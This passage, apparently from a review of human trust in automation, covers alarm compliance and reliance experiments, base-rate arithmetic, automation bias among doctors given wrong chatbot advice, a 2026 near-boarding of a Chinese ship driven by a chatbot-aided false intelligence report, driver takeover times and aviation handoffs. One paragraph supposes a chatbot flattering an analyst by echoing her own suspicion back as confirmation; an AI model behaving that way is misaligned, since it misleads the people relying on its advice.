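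Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people respond this way. They had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a box while also watching a gauge and pressing a key if its value left a permitted range. The range changed on every trial, so reading the gauge took some mental arithmetic. After practice, each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge went out of range in half of them.

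One group had no help. The other three had an automated aid, a voice meant to announce each failure, and they knew in advance whether it would be perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. Both imperfect aids were right in 60 per cent of trials. The table gives each group's sensitivity, a standard measure of how well people tell failures from normal readings. Guessing would give a sensitivity of zero.

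| Group | Real failures announced | False alarms | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | n/a | n/a | 3.03 |
| Perfect aid | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 3.20 |
| Aid prone to false alarms | 40 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 2.04 |
| Aid prone to misses | 8 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 2.61 |

The aid that gave false alarms left people significantly worse at the task than having no aid. They still heeded it, accepting 93 per cent of its true alarms, but they also accepted 35 per cent of the false ones. Students whose aid missed failures did better, agreeing with every alarm it gave and catching 95 per cent of the failures it missed.

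Tracking error on the joystick task showed how much people relied on the aid's silence. Dixon and colleagues measured it only in the first seconds of each trial, before any alarm or failure. The false-alarm group's aid never missed a failure, so these students could have ignored the gauge until they heard the voice alarm. Yet their tracking error averaged 243, against roughly 100 to 130 in the groups with a perfect aid or none, which suggests that they were watching the gauge anyway. False alarms had weakened their reliance as well as their compliance. The miss-prone group averaged 182, but the difference between the two imperfect aids was not statistically significant, so the evidence that false alarms do more harm than misses comes from the gauge task.

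The students may have had reasons other than distrust for glancing early. The false-alarm aid gave an alert in nine trials out of ten, and each time the student had to do the arithmetic before answering, so starting early made sense even for someone who fully trusted that no alert meant no problem. This objection applies less to earlier experiments with simulated drones, because people in them typically met only two or three errors of one kind. In one of these, eye tracking showed that a high rate of false alarms made people look more at the gauges and less at their other tasks, but the drone experiments were too small to settle the question.

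Misses may also reduce compliance somewhat. In 2009 Stephen Rice had people search aerial photographs for weapons with an imperfect aid. False alarms mostly reduced compliance and misses mostly reduced reliance, but each also slightly weakened the other response. A common explanation for the broader effects of false alarms is that they interrupt people, whereas misses often go unnoticed. Rice and McCarley found some support for this in 2011, when the effect shrank in a version of the task that did not present false alarms as explicit messages. But this can't be the full explanation, because false alarms still weakened reliance and misses still left compliance unchanged in an experiment with 60 students that made both kinds of error obvious by giving feedback after every trial.

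### Rare events and false alarms

An alarm can be very accurate by ordinary standards and still be wrong nearly every time it sounds. Suppose a dangerous condition is present in one interval in 1,000, and the alarm sounds in 95 per cent of the intervals with the condition and 5 per cent of those without it. In 100,000 intervals, the alarm will sound 95 times for the 100 real events and 4,995 times when there is no danger, so only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or about 2 per cent, are real. If each interval lasts a minute, the operator hears three false alarms an hour and a real one roughly every 17 or 18 hours.

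Bayes' rule gives the same answer and shows that an incident changes the starting odds. An alarm multiplies the odds that the condition is present by the ratio of the two rates, 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19. In ordinary running, the odds start at 1 to 999 and rise to 19 to 999. If the operator smells smoke and two other instruments are drifting, the chance of the condition might already be 30 per cent. The odds then start at 3 to 7 and rise to 57 to 7, so the alarm is right about 89 per cent of the time.

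| | Ordinary running | Incident under way |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the condition before any signal | 0.1% | 30% |
| Chance if the alarm sounds | 1.9% | 89% |
| Chance if the alarm stays silent | 1 in 19,000 | 1 in 45 |

Over months of ordinary running, an operator may correctly learn that an alarm is nearly always false. If she carries this belief into an incident, she will dismiss an alarm that is very probably right. She may also trust silence too much, because it was almost perfect evidence of safety on a normal day but now leaves a 2 per cent chance of danger. The alarm works exactly as it did before, but she should comply with it more when it sounds and rely on it less when it is silent. She cannot do both by raising or lowering a single level of trust.

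Even in ordinary operation, it may be right to respond to an alarm that is usually false. By the same reasoning as for the trust threshold, responding is worthwhile when the chance that the alarm is real, multiplied by the loss prevented, exceeds the loss caused by responding. If that chance is 1.9 per cent, the loss prevented has to be about 54 times the loss caused. Glancing at another instrument easily meets that test, but shutting down a plant may not. Someone who responds slowly to such an alarm because they look around first does not necessarily trust it too little.

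Parasuraman and Riley attribute many false alarms to designers who choose an alarm's trigger point without considering how rare the hazard is. The choice is hard even for designers who do consider it. If the sensor's readings follow bell curves of equal width with and without the hazard, as the textbook model assumes, a stricter trigger point could cut the false-alarm rate in the example from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent. More than a third of alarms would then be real, but the sensor would catch only 58 per cent of real events instead of 95. Engineers in safety-critical fields usually prefer the false alarms, because a miss can kill someone. That choice is easier to defend for one alarm than for fifty in a control room, where they all try the same operator's patience. The same arithmetic applies to approval prompts from AI agents if almost every action they cover is harmless.

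### Automation bias

Automation bias, or giving too much weight to automated advice, leads to two kinds of error. People make errors of commission (misplaced compliance) when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission (misplaced reliance) when they miss something because the automation did not flag it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick showed both errors in 1999 with students in a simple flight simulation. All the students had accurate gauges, and some also had an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Students with the aid responded to only 59 per cent of the events it missed, while students without it responded to 97 per cent of the same events. When the aid's instructions contradicted the gauges, students followed the aid about two-thirds of the time.

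Professionals also follow false automated advice, and may not realize that they do. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review describes a simulator study in which every pilot who received a false automated instruction to shut off an engine did so. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would not shut down an engine because of such an alert alone, and would only reduce it to idle. How much people say they trust an alert may therefore be a poor predictor of how they will respond to one.

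Researchers have suggested that people rely too much on automation because checking takes effort, because they tend to credit automation with better analysis than their own, and because they work less hard when they share a task, whether with a machine or another person. McBride, Rogers and Fisk found in 2011 that busier people complied more with automation, although their reliance on its silence did not change.

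A person can follow wrong advice without being biased. If an aid is right 95 per cent of the time and a person working alone is right 80 per cent of the time, she will do better by always following the aid than by always relying on her own judgement, but she will still be wrong in one case out of 20. To show bias, an investigator needs to establish that she had contrary evidence, or could have obtained it with reasonable effort, and gave it too little weight. The students and pilots in these simulators had such evidence on their instruments, but people following instructions in an evacuation often have much less.

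### Doctors and wrong AI advice

In a 2023 experiment on automation bias, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. With correct suggestions, radiologists at all levels of experience gave the right rating about 80 per cent of the time. With wrong ones, the figure fell to about 20 per cent for the inexperienced, 25 per cent for the moderately experienced and 46 per cent for the very experienced.

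Chatbots can now give advice on almost any case and argue for it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary reference sources. Half of the doctors had six sound recommendations, while the other half had three that were sound and three into which the researchers had put deliberate errors. Graders who did not know each doctor's group scored the differential diagnosis, the evidence for and against it, and the proposed next steps.

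Doctors with sound advice scored 85 per cent on average, and those with partly wrong advice scored 73 per cent. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If it all came from the three flawed cases, the doctors would have lost about 28 points on each. Consulting the chatbot was voluntary, and every doctor had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may have helped somewhat, but it clearly did not stop wrong advice from lowering scores.

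Both experiments compare good advice with bad advice, which makes the effect of overtrust look larger than it is, because some of the gap comes from correct advice raising scores. A doctor who ignored the chatbot completely would also score below a colleague who had received six correct answers. Measuring the harm from wrong advice would require another group that received no advice. The experimenters also made wrong advice much more common than it should be in any product fit for a clinic, so the results cannot show whether doctors would be better off without such a system. They do show that many doctors fail to catch wrong advice on cases they are qualified to judge.

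### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military. An AI chatbot had helped produce the report, which said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN broke the story in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which cited four anonymous sources.

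US forces prepared an armed boarding party and launched aircraft. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that its analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo, according to the CNN passages in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war".

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the fullest summary of the analyst's part. The analyst, who worked for Special Operations Command, queried the chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest. To identify the cargo, the chatbot reportedly drew on both public sources and classified signals intelligence. The analyst then had AI write up the result in the usual format for intelligence reports.

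Keating (2026) points out in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that nobody has explained exactly how the analyst used AI to reach the conclusion, or how the error came to light. It is therefore unclear whether the manifest plainly contradicted the chatbot, whether the chatbot's answer contained any warning of doubt, and whether the analyst checked anything. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and US Central Command did not immediately respond either, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

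Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, but it can't yet be established without knowing what other evidence the analyst had. It fits the people who received the report less well, because they seem to have learned only at the last moment that AI was involved. They trusted a colleague and a familiar format, which would normally mean that someone had weighed the sources. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers failed to question their data long before AI, but that AI makes it easier to feel confident and harder to see where the data came from.

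Cargoes of nuclear weapons parts are rare enough that everyone had reason to check the alarm. Suppose, for illustration, that one cargo in 10,000 contains such parts, and that a chatbot flags all of those cargoes and one in 100 of the harmless ones. About 99 of every 100 cargoes it flags would be harmless. The analyst may have had particular grounds to suspect this ship, which would raise the odds. But rereading the underlying intelligence is far quicker and less dangerous than boarding a Chinese vessel in wartime.

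Unlike an alarm, a chatbot's advice also depends on the question it is asked. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* cites a Princeton paper which found that talking to a popular chatbot affected people much as confirmatory evidence does, raising their confidence without bringing them closer to the truth. It also cites Wharton business school research which found that people using such systems gradually spend less time checking the output, and sometimes follow it even when they know it is wrong. An analyst who already suspects a ship could get back a well-written version of her own suspicion and treat it as a second opinion. It is not known whether this happened in the spring of 2026.

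### Remedies and their limits

A graded alarm gives different signals for strong and weak evidence. The sensor in the earlier example could show red when a reading passes the strict trigger point and amber when it passes only the lenient one. The figures below use the same bell-curve model.

| Signal | Real events per 100,000 intervals | False alarms | Chance it is right, ordinary running | Chance it is right, incident under way |
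|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 58 | 100 | 37% | Over 99% |
| Amber | 37 | 4,895 | Under 1% | 76% |

The operator can now stop other work for red and take a quick look for amber, which is a large improvement on 5,090 identical alarms. But 37 of the 95 real events that the sensor detects produce only an amber signal, and she will learn from experience that amber means nothing, even though it is right three times out of four during an incident. Grading alarms makes distrust more selective but doesn't ensure that it changes when conditions do. An alarm that also used other evidence of an incident could do better, if its designers had a good estimate of how likely the hazard is in each situation.

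Automation can also display how certain it is. In 2006 McGuirl and Sarter gave 30 flying instructors in a simulator an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Those who saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence stalled less often than those who knew only its overall reliability, and were more likely to change their response when the first one did not work. The display helps only if the stated confidence is accurate. When it isn't, people may trust the figure too much, and a wrong answer marked as 95 per cent certain could be harder to reject than one with no figure.

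Some designs make people think before they see the advice, for example by having them decide first or by delaying the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested such designs in 2021 with 199 people choosing healthier substitutes for ingredients in meals. The designs reduced acceptance of wrong AI advice more than simply explaining the advice did. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so a hospital or software firm that acts on user feedback may well remove them.

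Deciding before seeing the AI's advice can also create undertrust. In a 2022 experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI assistance. Those who had to record a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. Agreeing less helps when wrong advice is the main danger, but does harm when the AI is usually better than the reader.

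None of these measures would have alerted the officers who received the report on the Chinese ship. The officers needed a label saying that a chatbot had identified the cargo, with a link to the intelligence behind the claim. According to Schuler, CNN found no single standard in the US military and intelligence agencies for verifying AI-generated information.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, passed in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This includes enabling overseers to remain aware of automation bias, their possible tendency to rely too much on the system's output, particularly when the system offers information or recommendations for human decisions. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

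The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval, including many medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Organisations should therefore check the amended timetable as well as the 2024 text to see whether the duty already applies to a particular system.

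Awareness alone may not be enough to prevent these errors. Wrong advice still lowered the scores of the doctors in Pakistan, who had spent 20 hours learning about AI. In Bahner, Hüper and Manzey's plant simulation, people checked the aid more if they had seen it fail in training. A provider could offer such training, but Article 14 does not specifically require it. Skitka and colleagues also found that people made fewer errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

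The article has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by matching faces on camera. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate verification is important, since Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that two-person crews who shared an automated aid missed as many unflagged events as people working alone.

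## How does trust affect a handover of control?

A takeover request gives a driver a limited time to take control of the car. A doctor who doubts an AI system's diagnosis can usually look for more evidence, but a driver whose car is about to stop steering has to take the wheel whether or not she trusts the car. Her trust affects where she is looking and what she is holding when the request comes, and what she does in the next few seconds.

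Most experiments on handovers simulate conditionally automated cars, which drive themselves on certain roads. The driver may read or watch a film but must take over when the car signals. Looking away is therefore not misuse in these cars, although it is in the partly automated cars discussed earlier. Overtrust in these conditionally automated cars often means expecting more warning before a handover, or more help after it, than the car can give.

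### The steps of a takeover

A driver is reading on a tablet while her car drives itself at 110 km/h. The car detects that roadworks have closed the lane ahead and sounds a tone to signal that she must take over. She has to notice the tone, look up, understand the scene, choose an action, take the controls and bring the car back to steady driving. These steps overlap, and trust can affect each one differently.

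Noticing the request is usually the easiest step, because designers make requests hard to miss. Overtrust interferes mainly by affecting what the driver does beforehand. If she believes she will never have to take over, she may put on headphones or fall asleep. If she then misses the request, she may go on thinking that the car is driving, a form of mode confusion. A driver with too little trust will probably notice at once, and may even take over before any request, when nothing is wrong with the car's driving.

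Next, she has to look up from the tablet. An overtrusting driver may finish her paragraph first because she assumes there is plenty of time. Undertrust can also cause a delay if she distrusts the request itself. If several earlier requests came when nothing was visibly wrong, she may treat this one as another false alarm.

Drivers can take longer to understand the scene than to take hold of the wheel. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on takeovers and cites evidence that the time drivers need to get their hands and feet ready hardly varies between situations, perhaps because the movement is close to a reflex. But the driver also needs to know why she has to take over, how fast the traffic beside her is moving and whether there is a gap. If she has not looked at the road for ten minutes, she has to find all of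 this out from scratch. A driver who never trusted the car enough to read a book on the way may already know that there is a lorry in the next lane, but she has given up most of the benefit of the automation.

When a driver chooses how to act, she relies on her expectations for anything she hasn't seen. If she trusts the car too much, she may assume that it will keep slowing down after the handover, and brake too late. If she trusts it too little, she may assume that a crash is imminent and brake hard in front of a lorry when a gentle lane change would have been enough. Trust also affects how she first turns the wheel. She may steer too lightly because she expects the car to correct her, or wrench the wheel because she thinks the car will resist.

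Steady driving can take much longer to return. In a 2014 simulator study by Merat and colleagues, drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after the automation gave back control. A driver who trusts the automation too much may switch it on again while she is still among the traffic cones. One who trusts it too little may keep driving by hand through the night, when she is tired enough to drive worse than the automation.

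High trust could slow the early steps of a takeover but improve the later ones, if a calmer driver steers more smoothly. A study that measures only reaction time would miss that improvement.

### Out of the loop and out of practice

People who take over a task they had left to automation often do it worse than people who have been doing it all along. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. It happens partly because operators lose track of the situation in the short term, and partly because they gradually lose skill.

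In 1995 Endsley and Kiris showed the short-term effect in people who made navigation decisions with an expert system. When the system failed, people who had been relying on it took longer to decide, and this delay was associated with poorer awareness of the situation. People who had taken some part in the decisions lost less awareness than those whose system had decided everything. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively working out answers to passively receiving them.

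Even a driver with well-calibrated trust, who knows exactly what her car can't do and watches the road for that reason, may understand the traffic less well than if she had been steering. If an investigator finds that she was slow to understand the scene, that alone doesn't show that she trusted the car too much.

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers may automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable, but then leave those operators "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate" (reprinted on the pilot's blog Inner Airmanship, *Isn't it ironic, don't you think*, 2018). One of these tasks is taking over when the automation cannot cope. Operators then need manual skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to diagnose the fault, but they can lose both because they get little practice while the automation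 is working.

Bainbridge illustrates the effect of skill with studies of process operators who had to move a plant's output to a new level. Experienced operators did this smoothly with very few actions, whereas inexperienced ones overshot the target and swung back and forth around it. An experienced operator who has spent years watching automation may come to perform like an inexperienced one. Operators also usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, which demands more skill than normal operation.

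Pilots seem to lose some of these skills faster than others. In 2014 Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their instrument scanning and hand-flying were mostly intact, even among pilots who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with cognitive tasks that automation normally does for them, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Bainbridge's argument therefore holds up better for cognitive skill than for manual skill, at least in people who once learned both thoroughly. A driver who has used automation since passing her test may never have developed much skill.

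Practice also has to match the conditions of the takeover. A driver who automates every motorway journey still drives by hand in town, but she gets no practice at motorway speeds, when the car is most likely to hand back control. Before Air France 447 crashed in 2009, its autopilot disconnected and the crew had to fly by hand at cruising altitude, where airline pilots had hardly any practice.

Skill loss can make people rely more on automation without making them overtrust it. Under the earlier rule for stepping in, a pilot with a 98 per cent chance of landing safely by hand has a trust threshold of 0.979, so she should not leave the landing to automation that succeeds 96 per cent of the time. If lack of practice reduces her chance to 95 per cent, the threshold falls to 0.949 and she should use the automation. She will then practise even less. Each decision is correct by the rule, but she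 will be less likely to land safely when the automation hands back control and she has to land by hand.

### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), the usual starting point for takeover times, combined the results of 129 studies. Takeover times averaged 2.72 seconds across 520 cases and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Takeovers were faster when the situation was urgent, when drivers had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request included sound or vibration. They were slower when drivers were holding a device or doing a visual task. Age had no consistent effect.

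These results suggest how trust could slow a takeover, since drivers who trust the car are more likely to pick up a phone or watch a film. But each case in the analysis is an average for a group of drivers. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that individuals could have been much slower, and that collisions come from the outliers. They add that the analysis covered only how long drivers took, not how well they drove. Groups with slower averages also varied more, so anything that delays a typical driver probably delays the slowest drivers more.

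Other evidence on takeover times is less consistent. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, by Liang and colleagues, covers 51 studies and links heavier traffic to faster takeovers. But in one experiment it includes, young drivers without a side task took longer in heavy traffic (3.52 seconds) than in light traffic (2.58 seconds). Takeover times can also be much shorter in real cars than in simulators. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. These takeovers were made by test drivers, whose job was to watch the road.

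Drivers also respond more slowly when they have more time to take over. In a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, they took an average of 2.10 seconds when they had five seconds and 2.89 seconds when they had seven. A slow response can therefore mean either that a driver was unprepared or that she saw she had time to look around first.

Takeover times usually have a skewed distribution, in which most drivers are fairly quick and a few are very slow. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times form a bell curve, has this shape. Suppose that drivers who glance at the road regularly have a median takeover time of 3 seconds, and that the logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.5. The share who need more than 7 seconds is then

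1 − Φ(ln(7/3) ÷ 0.5) = 1 − Φ(1.69) ≈ 4.5 per cent,

where Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If looking away for long periods raises the median to 4.5 seconds, the share rises to about 19 per cent. The average takeover time rises only from 3.4 to 5.1 seconds, still well within the budget, so an engineer who looked only at averages could easily overlook the problem.

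Even these figures are too optimistic, because Liang and colleagues count takeover time only up to the driver's first deliberate use of the wheel or brake, and she still needs time to avoid the roadworks. They call the remaining time the takeover buffer, which is the time budget minus the takeover time. In a 2021 study by Li, Wang and colleagues, four seconds was the shortest of four buffers that kept collisions within a preset limit. The table applies that figure to the invented drivers.

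| Time budget | Respond too late, glancing regularly | Respond too late, looking away | Under 4 seconds left, glancing regularly | Under 4 seconds left, looking away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 4.5% | 19% | 50% | 79% |
| 10 seconds | 0.8% | 5.5% | 8% | 28% |
| 15 seconds | Under 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 4% |

The last two columns include the drivers who respond too late. With a seven-second budget, which is common in experiments, even among the more attentive drivers, half would have less than the four-second buffer. Longer budgets probably help less than the table suggests, because real drivers would use some of the extra time before acting.

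Across published experiments, Liang and colleagues found that takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer averaged 6.00 seconds at the budgets the experimenters recommended. They infer that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time. The evidence for this ratio is weak because, in eight of the ten experiments behind it, the experimenters recommended a budget at least as long as the longest they had tested, and several had tested nothing above eight seconds. The average buffer therefore depends partly on which budgets the experimenters chose to test.

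A time budget can also be too long. Liang and colleagues describe the relation between budget and outcome as an inverted U. Outcomes are poor when the budget is shorter than the driver needs, improve as it grows, and then decline gently. The decline comes mostly from inefficiency, discomfort, and the risk that drivers will mistake a very early request for a false alarm. Nobody has yet measured the curve, and its peak may differ widely between drivers. In one experiment, older drivers preferred a budget of 45 seconds to 15 seconds.

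The right-hand side of the curve is partly a problem of trust. If a driver looks up, sees an empty road and decides that the car has overreacted, she learns to respond less promptly next time. She would have less cause to doubt the request to take over if it gave a reason and a distance, such as "lane closed in 600 metres".

Liang and colleagues propose that cars should predict how long each driver will need to take over and add a suitable buffer. This works best for predictable events, such as a motorway exit on the car's map. To give 15 seconds' warning at 110 km/h, the car must detect a problem about 460 metres ahead, which may be impossible if the problem is a stationary car. A driver who is used to generous warnings before planned handovers could be badly unprepared for a sudden one.

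### Does trust predict how well people take over?

In *Exploring How Physio-Psychological States Affect Drivers’ Takeover Performance in Conditional Automated Vehicles*, Wang, Wang and colleagues found that higher trust was associated with better takeovers. Their 42 drivers each completed 21 takeovers in a simulator, with ten seconds for each. The car handed over control because of a motorway exit, an accident or fog. Before each handover, drivers either did a mental task aloud, such as counting backwards in threes, or had no side task.

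Drivers who trusted the automation more braked more gently and stayed closer to the centre of the lane, but they also took longer to respond. Both relationships were weak. An increase of one standard deviation in trust was associated with takeover quality that was 0.08 standard deviations better and takeover time that was 0.14 standard deviations longer. Wang and colleagues suggest that trusting drivers are under less stress when they take back control. With ten seconds available, responding slightly later might also have done no harm.

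The direction of causation is uncertain because drivers filled in the trust questionnaire after each takeover, although the experimenters asked them to answer for the period before it. A driver who had just handled the car well might have reported more trust as a result.

In *From Overtrust to Distrust* (2025), 26 young drivers in South Korea searched for circles on a tablet while a simulated car drove, and took over four times. The half who trusted the car more after a practice session reacted no more slowly than the other half. Across the experiment, higher trust was associated with finding more circles per second, though the difference in this rate between the two halves was not statistically significant.

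The experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a modest delay. Trust rose during the session, mainly among drivers who had started with little, and the results are compatible with reactions slowing by almost half a second between the first takeover and the last. A delay of that size matters little when drivers have 15 seconds to take over, but it could matter a great deal when they have only four. The experiment also measured only the time to the first use of the controls, so it cannot confirm or contradict Wang and colleagues' finding about quality.

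Trust may have made so little difference in both experiments because the experimenters decided what the drivers did while the car was driving. In the South Korean experiment, they told everyone to do as well as possible on the tablet, which gave all the drivers a reason to look away from the road, whether or not they trusted the car. The tasks in Wang and colleagues' experiment were spoken, so even very trusting drivers could keep watching the road. On a real journey, drivers choose what to do, and trust probably has its largest effect through that choice.

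Some earlier research supports this explanation. In 2018 Körber, Baseler and Bengler gave drivers introductions meant to raise or lower their trust in the automation. Drivers with higher trust spent less time looking at the road and came closer to a collision. Because the experimenters changed trust before the drive, this is better evidence that trust affects takeovers than a correlation with ratings given afterwards. Payre and colleagues found in 2016 that more trusting drivers were slower to take over, but suggested that practice could weaken the link. Drivers in both newer experiments had practised a takeover first.

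*The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes* (Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulator study from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), presented at PSAM 18, a conference on risk assessment. In the study, the automated car began to follow the vehicle in front too closely. In half of the drives, the driver received a message to brake when the gap became dangerous, and in the other half the driver had to notice the danger without a message.

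The 50 drivers in the analysis rated their trust on a scale of 1 to 7, averaging 4.66 after drives with a warning and 3.90 after drives without one. Over the whole session, the share who agreed that they would feel safe in an automated vehicle fell from 74 to 28 per cent. These results show how takeovers affect trust, but not whether trust affects takeovers. Correa-Jullian and colleagues plan to combine the ratings with reaction times and crashes in later work.

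Pooling all of the drives in that later analysis could be misleading. Drivers who received no warning trusted the car less, and they may also have braked later because nothing alerted them. Low trust could then appear to have caused poor takeovers when the missing warning had caused both. A fairer test would compare drivers within the same warning condition, using the trust they reported before the drive.

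The evidence does not support using a trust score to predict how well a driver will take over. A manufacturer deciding when to issue a takeover request can get more useful information from where the driver is looking and what she is holding. Trust is more relevant to designing the journey before the request, including what the car encourages her to do and what it has taught her to expect.

### Choosing a handover or having it imposed

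A driver must take over when her lane is about to end, but in a cockpit or control room, handing a task to or from the automation may be optional, so the designer can let the operator decide. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested how much this choice matters (*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, November 2025).

The 24 participants were qualified Army aviators who averaged about 2,600 flying hours. Each did four tasks at once on a desktop computer: responding to warning lights, setting radio frequencies on instruction, keeping a moving circle on a target and managing fuel levels. Software estimated their workload from the tasks in progress. The software selected a task to automate when the estimate became too high, and one to give back when it became too low.

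With voluntary handoffs, a switch changed colour to suggest the transfer and the pilot decided whether to make it. With forced handoffs, the software made the transfer and the pilot could not reverse it. The pilots also used two kinds of display. The transparent display had an extra panel showing the workload estimate and the thresholds for switching, and it gave pilots some control over how the software made its decisions. The opaque display had only the switches. Every pilot completed a ten-minute session with each of the four combinations of handoff and display, in varying order.

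The automation was programmed to make mistakes, with target scores of 80 per cent on most tasks and 85 per cent on tracking. This was about the level of a novice or slightly better, so handing over every task would have been a poor strategy. The automation's performance was the same in all four sessions.

The handoff method had a significant effect on the combined measure of trust (*p* = 0.002), but transparency did not (*p* = 0.098). The difference was mainly in where pilots looked, and Vogl and colleagues interpret less watching as more trust. With forced handoffs, pilots spent 18 per cent of their looking time on the fuel task while it was automated if the display was opaque, and 33 per cent if it was transparent. With voluntary handoffs, they spent 12 and 14 per cent. The difference between handoff methods was significant on its own only for the fuel task, and the pilots' questionnaire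 ratings of the automation did not differ significantly between methods.

A pilot may watch an automated task for reasons other than distrust. If the software can return the fuel task to her at any moment, she needs to know the state of the tanks. Vogl and colleagues also describe trust under voluntary handoffs as better calibrated, but they had no standard for how much watching was correct. Moray and Inagaki's objection to the complacency experiments also applies here. Because the automation made regular mistakes, the pilots who watched more may have been using it more sensibly.

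Other results support voluntary handoffs more strongly. The experimenters periodically froze the simulation and asked the pilots questions about it. Pilots scored 0.85 and 0.82 out of 1 on understanding the situation with voluntary handoffs, compared with 0.70 and 0.57 with forced ones. One question was about which tasks had recently been automated, which is easier to answer for pilots who worked the switches themselves. But a handover requires knowing who has which task. Scores on the radio task were also much higher with voluntary handoffs, at 62 and 77 per cent compared with 48 and 41. However, pilots with voluntary handoffs were worse at reporting simple facts about the current display, perhaps because deciding about the suggestions took some of their attention.

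Vogl and colleagues found that transparency raised workload (*p* = 0.002), though they had expected the extra information to lower it by reducing uncertainty. They suggest that the panel gave busy pilots one more thing to look at, and recommend opaque displays as the default in demanding flight, with explanations available on request.

This conclusion needs caution. The pilots did not rate their workload as significantly higher with the transparent display. The effect came mainly from two performance measures, multitasking efficiency and the warning-light task, and the report's averages show that pilots did better on both with the transparent display. They also predicted what would happen next better, scoring 0.72 and 0.54 with the transparent display and 0.21 and 0.36 with the opaque one. The report's text states the opposite in each case. Unless the published averages are wrong, the experiment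 is a poor reason to hide information from pilots.

The finding that transparency did not by itself raise trust is easier to accept, and it need not count against transparent displays. A panel that shows the limits of mediocre automation might properly lower some pilots' trust and raise others'. To find out whether transparency helps pilots match their trust to the automation's reliability, the experimenters would have had to vary how well the automation performed and check whether trust changed accordingly.

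Vogl and colleagues would still allow forced handoffs in emergencies, with a clear reason and a quick way for the pilot to regain control. Car makers can partly apply this idea. For a motorway exit two kilometres ahead, the car could let the driver choose when to take over within the next minute, so she can finish her paragraph and look around first. For a closed lane 200 metres ahead, she has less than seven seconds at 110 km/h, so the car has to set the time of the handover.

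## What happens when people are wrong about which mode they are in?

Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about which mode the automation is in, or about who has control. It can happen when automation changes what it is doing without a signal, such as a takeover request to a driver, or with a signal that nobody notices. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) gives the example of someone who presses the power button on a universal remote to start the DVD player but turns off the television because the remote was in TV mode.

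"Mode" here usually means one of the automation's own settings. But a person who is wrong about the setting may also be wrong about the operating mode, and continue routine monitoring when she should take over. She often discovers the mistake through an automation surprise, when the automation does something unexpected or fails to do something she expected.

### Surprised pilots

Much of the early evidence comes from *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993), a study of how airline pilots used the flight management system of the Boeing 737-300. This system can fly a route and altitude profile the pilots have entered. It offers at least five ways of changing altitude and sometimes changes mode by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or its speed leaves the permitted range.

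One airline sent a survey to 887 pilots, and about two-thirds of the 135 who replied agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them. Pilots with an incident to report may have been more likely to reply. One crew had levelled off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, but had not changed the cruise altitude in the computer. When they reached the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 to 190 knots before they worked out why. Once they started down, the computer set a descent rate of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

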